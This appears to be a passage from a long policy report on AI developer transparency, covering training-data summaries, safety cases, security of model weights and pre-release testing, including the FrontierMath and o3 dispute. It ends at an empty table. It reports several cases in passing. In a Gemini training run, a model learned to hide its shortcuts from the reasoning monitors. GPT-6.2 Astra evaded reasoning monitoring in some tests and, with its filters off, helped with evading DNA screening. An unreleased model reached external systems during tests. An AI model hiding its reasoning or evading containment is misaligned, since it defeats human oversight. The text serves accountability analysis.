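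The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has been collecting and grading these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most acknowledged using Common Crawl but did not give the version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, even though the form has a section on illegal content.

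AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, which it grades for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 received C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. The only developer with an A+ for both was Pleias, a small French company. This shows that a developer can fill in the form well, although Pleias trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it has little to fear from disclosing its sources.

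AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. The list is preliminary and may be too long. For example, it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google lists in its summary as a member of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The lab and the companies disagree about, among other things, whether one summary can cover a whole family.

Many summaries were late. The obligation began in August 2025, but in December the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without any meaningful summary. The EU could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days earlier. The fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which may help explain why the same companies wrote more for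 the EU than for California.

### Why companies hold back

Companies usually cite trade secrecy to justify withholding this information, but that does not explain everything they leave out. Goodwin describes the choice and processing of data as the "secret recipe" of a model. Yet a competitor would gain little from learning that Anthropic had once used LibGen, since pirated book collections were well known in the industry, while authors had a great deal to gain from knowing.

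*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much the way a developer obtains training data can matter. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that fair use did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Its liability came from how it had obtained the books, which is what a disclosure about data acquisition should cover.

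California's AB 2013 gives a company's lawyers little reason to recommend candour. The penalty for a vague statement is $2,500 per violation, so it would take 600,000 violations to match the settlement. Copyright owners also can't easily enforce the law themselves. According to Shen and colleagues, they would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, rather than because it used their work, and even then they could not collect civil penalties.

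Companies have a reasonable case against listing every work they train on. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, so almost any large collection of recent text contains a lot of protected material. Goodwin notes that the licensing status of data from public sources is often hard to verify. Courts also haven't settled when training is fair use. A company that published a full list might face thousands of claims over conduct that turns out to be legal, and defending them would be expensive even if it won every one. In December 2025 Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that he said AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders,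 and that he cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press.

Rights holders can reply that they cannot license, refuse or challenge a use they do not know about. Blocking a crawler today does nothing about the pages it copied last year. Private deals help organisations large enough to get them, but not most authors. A lawsuit can give rights holders access to the data, and a federal court has let plaintiffs in a case against OpenAI inspect its training data, but they had to sue before they could see it. If a company obtained the works illegally, its wish to avoid being sued is a poor reason for secrecy.

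The reply seems stronger when the dispute is over how works were acquired, as in *Bartz*. The companies' objection is stronger against a demand to list every work. One possible compromise is a lookup service that tells owners whether a work they submit was in the training data. Shen and colleagues consider this the minimum that would assure owners of copyright protection, and say that no current policy requires it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) took a similar approach. As introduced, it would have let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to notify them or give them a list of materials.

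A lookup service would not be simple to build. A search for exact wording would miss paraphrases and translations, and somebody with access to the data would have to check that the answers were honest. Owners could not reliably check by prompting the model, because models can fail to reproduce text they were trained on and can sometimes produce text that was not in their training data.

Naming the largest sources, as the Index calls for, takes much less work. But books take up far less of the training data than web pages, so a developer could truthfully name its five largest sources and leave out a pirated library. A better rule would also require developers to name any source, however small, that they used without the owner's permission and did not find on the open web.

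## What should developers say about risks and safeguards?

Bommasani and colleagues asked developers to disclose a model's risks, the measures they take against those risks, and how the measures address them. OpenAI and its main competitors now publish long documents about risks and measures. Explanations of why the measures are enough are much harder to find, and without one a reader can't tell whether the measures make a model safe.

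The connection also matters to companies that build on a model. Suppose a developer runs a filter on its own servers to keep its model from helping with weapons. The filter protects businesses that use the model through those servers, but a business that downloads the weights and runs the model itself needs to know that it must supply its own filter.

### One risk from start to finish

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is a good test case because both OpenAI and outside testers have published results on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

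OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy from April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model, rates Astra as High for biological and chemical threats.

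Independent tests support a high rating. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio also tested a version without biological safeguards on a task that involves getting dangerous sequences past DNA manufacturers' screening. That version scored 69.8%, slightly below the previous model.

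OpenAI trains the released model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block them. SecureBio switched off the classifiers in an early version to see whether the model would refuse on its own. Earlier models had refused every request in the DNA-screening task, but this one refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the method, which a user might then apply to the dangerous sequence.

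SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model a week later. The updated model refused every request with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

This public record is unusually complete, and it shows that outside testing led to a fix, but it has gaps. A virology test measures knowledge, and it is unclear how much closer a score of 61% brings a novice to a working weapon. Some exploratory tests in the system card are even less direct measures of the threat. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites one by OpenAI that asks the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another by Sequitur Research in which the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. There are good reasons to use harmless organisms,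 but readers have to trust that the results are informative about harmful ones.

The evidence for the repair is also weaker than "100%" suggests. The updated model passed the same benchmark that had exposed the problem, and passing a new one would have been stronger evidence. SecureBio notes that users might get around the classifiers with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and that OpenAI might switch the classifiers off for trusted customers. OpenAI found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting this plainly but thought the change had only partly solved the problem.

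The argument is incomplete because OpenAI's framework does not quantify "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outsiders therefore know who decides but not what test result would have stopped the release.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI developers, who would set out a safety objective, the argument that they have met it, the evidence for each step, and the conditions under which the argument holds.

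For Astra, one claim might be that the released product refuses to help anyone evade DNA screening, and another that the model would still refuse if the classifiers failed. SecureBio's figure of 2.1% disproved the second claim for the early version, but not the first. A list of test results would just give the two figures. In a safety case, the developer would have to say whether the product was still safe enough with one layer of protection instead of two. It would also have to defend the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, which no benchmark can settle.

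After the draft, the working group added only one sentence about safety cases to its report, saying that openness about them "provides clarity into how developers justify decisions around model safety". A safety case would provide the explanation of release decisions that the Center for Democracy & Technology had requested. The working group did not say whether developers should publish safety cases in full.

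Safety cases can also miss serious dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case missed the danger because they had assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to make the same assumption.

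### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI turned to safety cases after a problem in its cybersecurity testing. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

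On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

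The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave well, how they confine it during training, and how they monitor it. The journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main rules:

- A colleague who did not write the safety case writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
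- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent is probably the best protection against the Nimrod problem, because it makes someone responsible for finding faults. But the reviewers are still OpenAI executives, and the guidelines do not give an outsider a veto.

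The public would see little of this. Bu reports that internal oversight bodies can read the safety cases and that auditors should have enough access to check them. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings, including why the safety case had failed, and the changes it made, but the public might never see a successful safety case. The September document is guidance for writing safety cases, not a completed example, and it covers training, whereas the biological risk above arises mainly from release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

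Much therefore depends on the auditors and on staff who are willing to object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed several allegations about their conduct and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged the company to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are hardly neutral about their own dismissal, but their warning bears on whether the new system can work, because staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to object openly.

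### How far can safety frameworks be compared?

A safety case concerns a particular model or training run. A safety framework is the general policy behind it, in which a developer says which risks it tracks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Large developers must now publish one by law, so many are available to compare.

Companies use the same words for different things. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical level. A reader who saw the word in both documents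 could easily misunderstand one of them.

Companies also disagree about which risks to track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Either choice may be defensible, but if a company does not track a risk, its models cannot cross a threshold for it.

Developers also keep changing these documents. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version weakened an earlier promise to pause training if safeguards were not ready, and added regular public reports on risk. OpenAI has had two frameworks since May. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies relevant parts of that approach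 to OpenAI's duties in California and the EU. It covers released models, but internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they might evade human oversight. eWeek reported that by August OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues. They graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, a gap that also appears in the Astra example.

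These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation engineers have decades of accidents to learn from, and can estimate the chance of an engine failure much better than anyone can estimate the chance that a chatbot will help a terrorist. But the demanding standard is a poor excuse for the 52% figure, which is based entirely on practices that at least one AI company already follows.

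The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on 35 indicators and asked eight experts to grade eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−. No company received higher than a D in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

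Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy. The institute's experts also considered what companies do, but letter grades from a small panel depend heavily on who is on it, and the institute has a strong view of its own. Neither assessment shows that a C+ company's models are safer than a D company's. In both assessments, however, even the leading companies fell well short of what the graders wanted, which is unlikely to be entirely due to the graders.

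### What a company can teach by admitting a mistake

The most useful disclosures are sometimes about failures. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which its penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

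Together, the numbers show that the training had partly taught the model to leave its shortcuts out of the text its supervisors read. If Google had published only the first number, the penalty would have looked like a success. The working group had cited OpenAI research suggesting that models could learn to hide their shortcuts in this way, and Google supplied an example from training a commercial model. Other developers can now check whether they have made the same mistake.

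If a developer's safety case relies on monitoring a model's reasoning, the developer should disclose whether it has ever penalised that reasoning in training and how well the monitoring still works. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. That result weakens any safety case that depends on such monitoring, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

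### Does candour punish the candid?

Google could have kept quiet, and a company lawyer might well have advised it to. Describing failures in detail gives material to journalists, competitors and people who want to sue, so a developer that publishes only two reassuring pages may look safer than one that discloses more. Mowshowitz's review is a small example. He gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached a High level in AI self-improvement, but he also used the company's own disclosures to argue that its safeguards would not be enough when it mattered most.

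Bommasani and colleagues argued that if every company's safety measures were public and independently verified, a company with poor practices would stand out, creating a "race to the top". They also thought that openness would protect careful companies in court, while those with "suspect safety practices" would be the most exposed to lawsuits.

There is little sign of such a race so far. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all five finished in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. The researchers suggested that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The argument about lawsuits is also weaker for bad news than for good. Disclosing a serious flaw may help a company because it warns customers, but it also proves that the company knew about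 the flaw.

Common rules would help, because a candid company loses less when its competitors have to answer the same questions. This may be one reason OpenAI said in September 2026 that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements and shared industry standards.

Even then, some of the penalty would remain. A company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it than one that barely looks, so even if both answer truthfully, the more careful one could appear worse. Developers should therefore have to report how hard they looked, including which tests they ran, how much effort they put into defeating their own safeguards, and which risks they did not examine. Readers could then tell whether a model had few known problems despite thorough testing or because nobody had tested it properly.

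## What should developers say about protecting model weights?

A developer can tell the public which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and who has tested those defences, without revealing how to get past them. Most developers in the 2025 Index name at least some of the measures that protect their weights. But a list of measures does not show whether they would stop a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence agency.

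### Why weights

Bommasani and colleagues singled out weights as "high-value assets" on which many applications depend. The study they relied on, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

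Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file, so a company can restrict and monitor transfers out of its systems.

Businesses' dependence on a model is a weaker reason to protect its weights from theft, because theft leaves the original in place and businesses can keep using it as before. Dependence is a better reason to protect weights against tampering or deletion, which RAND's study sets aside.

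The more serious worry is that a thief could run the copy without the classifiers on the developer's servers and retrain it to refuse less. The developer could not get the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### Outsiders and insiders

The working group asked about insiders as well as outsiders, and a company can be good at stopping one but not the other. Encryption and timely software updates do little to prevent theft by an engineer who has permission to open the files containing the model weights.

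Insider and outsider threats overlap, because an outsider can steal an employee's password, bribe or blackmail someone who has access, or get an accomplice hired. RAND therefore treats defences against insiders as useful against outsiders who pose as them. The experts it interviewed disagreed about many things, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

### RAND's five levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed more than 30 people, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include planting a portable device, compromising a supplier and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Anyone can buy one of the tools, a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

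The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each method was to work for each of five classes of attacker against a technology company with ordinary security. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, which consist mainly of state-backed groups. A company that has kept out criminals therefore can't assume it would keep out a state.

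From these ratings and further rounds of consultation, RAND built five security levels. Each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; logs of all sensitive interactions; outside security reviews |
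| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme; software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for models in public use; eight layers |

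RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that one would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are best read as informed opinion about what should work, since nobody has tested them by counting thefts.

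### Three practices in doubt

The working group named insider-threat detection, access controls and confidential computing as practices that leading developers may or may not be using. They are at quite different levels of RAND's scale, so a simple "yes" from a developer would mean something different for each.

Level 1 already includes some form of access control, and every leading developer almost certainly has some, but outsiders do not know how strict the controls are. At level 3, sensitive actions can require approval from more than one person, and staff reach the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

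Insider-threat detection first appears at level 3. It includes watching for unusual behaviour around the weights and hiring testers to act as disloyal employees. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2, so whether a developer has such a programme is a good indication of its security level.

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it, when ordinary encryption would have to be removed. The experts overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step. But RAND did not consider it ready for production use in mid-2024, so a developer that lacked it a year later was not necessarily careless.

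### What companies have disclosed

Two months after the California report came out, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provided the security scores the working group had lacked. Two of the paper's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Index.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including one to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then used an AI search tool to help find evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Agreement was lower than for the Index, partly because the commitments were vague.

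Three indicators covered the protection of model weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned a point for describing a secure environment, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned one for limiting access to staff who needed it. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. They differ because of how they score Palantir, a data analysis company. In the higher average, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. In the lower average, Palantir gets zero. The lower average is a better measure of disclosure, since Palantir did not have to disclose anything to get its points. Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments on either average. The average across all 30 indicators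 was 53%.

A company could protect its weights and still score zero, because the companies had promised to protect weights, not to publish how they did it. The scoring was also strict. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers but got no point because it had not clearly said it used such a programme for its own AI systems. Anthropic got no point for restricting access because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically saying they restricted access to weights.

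The 2025 Index used a broader criterion, which was whether a developer discloses the measures it uses to prevent theft or unauthorised release of its weights. Eight of 13 developers passed. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all, and point out that Anthropic and Google both passed even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This is good evidence that a general description is safe. But a pass doesn't show how well the measures work, and five of the 13 flagship models had open weights, so there was nothing to steal after release.

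Companies have more reason to discuss their security in 2026 because SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training runs had no live internet access and that its strongest models continually tested the containment. OpenAI introduced these measures to keep models from acting outside their test environments, but the measures may also make it harder to send weights out.

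Outsiders still have to guess at much of the rest. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), which extends the earlier framework from weights to technical know-how, notes that its lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". If a research organisation that specialises in the subject is unsure, customers and legislators are unlikely to know more.

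### Two incidents in October 2026

Two incidents show how much outsiders could have learned in advance from these disclosures. Neither company reported that anyone had reached its weights.

The first was an intrusion at Anthropic. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

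Before the October incident, Anthropic had two of the three points from Wang and colleagues and a pass in the Index. An outsider could have concluded that it took protecting its weights seriously, and nothing about the incident contradicts that. But neither score covers the company's business software, or whether someone who breaks into it could then reach the weights, which is what mattered in the incident. A developer's assurances after a break-in would be much easier to believe if it had already published that an outside team had tried and failed to get from its business software to its weights.

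The second incident involved an insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

Insider-threat detection was the only weight-security indicator that OpenAI failed in the study by Wang and colleagues. That result gave readers a reason to ask about it, but it would be unfair to call the result a prediction, because the evidence was almost two years old and OpenAI may have had a programme that it did not mention.

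The allegation also shows that the working group defined this area too narrowly. Its passage on security practices discusses only weights, so a developer could address it fully without mentioning the kind of spying alleged here. A microphone in a conference room can pick up ideas, even though it can't pick up weights. RAND warns that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and lists 44 ways to steal them.

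When a company says it found no sign of access to its model weights, the value of that assurance depends on how completely it logs contact with them. A company with patchy logs could honestly say the same thing after a theft. Developers should therefore say in advance whether their logs cover every copy of the weights, and after an incident they should say who examined the logs.

### What a developer can safely publish

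RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, but argues that outsiders need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. It is easier to decide which facts about weights would help a thief than to settle the wider dispute about openness and security.

The most useful fact a developer can disclose is which class of attacker its defences should be able to stop, whether or not it uses RAND's numbered levels. This doesn't reveal how the defences work. It does put a company with weak defences at more risk, because criminal gangs that learn it is only at level 2 will know they have a fair chance of stealing the weights. But customers and governments most need this information when the defences are weak. The company could tell the government first and publish later, as Charnock and colleagues proposed for some facts about internal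 models, which would give it a deadline for improving its defences.

A developer that claims to meet RAND's level 3 should say which settings the claim covers. RAND distinguishes five that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through the developer's servers, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. It warns that one poorly guarded copy can defeat otherwise thorough security, and it did not intend its levels as a certificate.

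A developer should also say whether anyone independent has checked its protections. It can safely publish the auditor's name, the date, the standard used, and the parts of the company the audit covered. It can also safely say whether testers tried to steal the weights and whether some of them played the part of employees. Knowing who did the audit and when helps an attacker very little, but it lets readers judge whether the firm was competent and independent.

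Developers can also safely disclose some measures of performance. OpenAI has said that it can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which shows how fast the halt works without explaining how to disable it. A developer could also say roughly how many people can copy its weights, but it should not name them, because the names would help anyone looking for someone to bribe.

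Developers should show auditors, but not the public, their configurations, network layouts and the exact behaviour that triggers an alarm, since an attacker could use these details directly. They should also keep unpatched flaws secret for a while. Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. A fix only helps once someone installs it. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw on an employee's home computer, although a patch had been available for more than two years. A developer should publish the details of a flaw only after confirming that it has updated its own machines, including those its staff use at home.

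## What should developers say about testing before release?

Developers should describe how they tested a model as well as how it scored, because changing the test conditions can more than double the score. Bommasani and colleagues wanted this information because tests before release give early evidence of a model's effects, and because readers may mistake the results for assurances of safety.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low score on a test of weapons knowledge can have several causes, not all of them reassuring. The model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Its safeguards may also have made it refuse to answer, in which case a user with a good jailbreak might still get an answer. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which cause applies.

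### Who did the testing, and on what terms

For tests by outsiders, the working group wanted developers to also disclose how much time and what level of access the testers had before release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could say publicly.

How much access testers have matters a great deal when they test for dangerous abilities. SecureBio found the early GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals only because it could switch off the classifiers. A tester with access only to the finished product could not have done that.

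Testing time matters because hurried testers have to skip steps. In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 extremely hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, errors in the connection to xAI's servers affected eight of them. Epoch had little time, so it did not retry those problems and generally counted them as wrong. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems, a score of 2%. Anyone who did not know about the errors would judge the model more harshly than the evidence justifies.

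Epoch also states on that page that xAI paid for the test and provided computing credits, that Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement, and that it publishes results whatever they are. These disclosures take two sentences, so effort is a poor excuse for leaving them out. An evaluator that wants more work from a developer has a reason to go easy on it, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the payment. Payment does not make a result wrong, though, and somebody has to pay for testing.

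In the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues found that only five of 13 companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

### FrontierMath and o3

The working group gave only one example of a test that needed clearer rules. It mentioned the testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath in a single sentence.

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. More than 60 mathematicians contributed and agreed to keep the problems confidential. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that most of the contributors expected Epoch to keep the problems fully private and run all the tests itself.

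On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems. Previous models had solved no more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper with a line thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

That was an understatement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it before the o3 announcement.

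Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in a reply to the LessWrong post that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who was paying. In a fuller statement, Epoch conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was involved. It had told only some of them.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on the problems. OpenAI went further, saying it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the problems it was holding back.

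A company that has the problems and answers can keep a promise not to train on them and still test each new version of a model on them, keeping whatever changes raise the score. Several commenters on LessWrong thought this was a bigger advantage than training on the problems. OpenAI's broader denial covers this use too, but outsiders could not check it.

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch measured a score of about 10% for the model, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's own higher score has possible explanations other than cheating. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since then. Epoch used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have allowed the model more computation or used a better "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and organises its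 work.

Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch did not know what test conditions had produced the higher score. The released model scored close to the lower figure, so OpenAI probably promoted a result from generous conditions rather than a false one. A reader in December had no good way to tell how generous those conditions were.

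The working group described the case as an assessment of o3 by Epoch AI before deployment, which seems to be a mistake. Epoch says it was not involved in running OpenAI's tests, and it published its own result on 18 April, two days after OpenAI published the o3 system card. If a group of experts could confuse a developer's own test with an outside one, other readers will too.

OpenAI was still advertising its FrontierMath scores in September 2026, so the economist Paul Romer was premature in writing of the benchmark's "collapse" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. But the benchmark had another flaw that neither side had mentioned. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems,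 and Epoch repaired 135 and removed 12. Both the well-known o3 scores therefore came from uncorrected versions of the test. Keeping the problems secret prevents models from learning the answers, but it also means most mathematicians can't check them for mistakes.

### What a score depends on

FrontierMath's funding was unusual, but many other scores depend just as heavily on test conditions. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives figures for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, evaluated a preview of o3 with and without a limit on computation. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports the foundation's results for GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, or sets of tools for the model to use.

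| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
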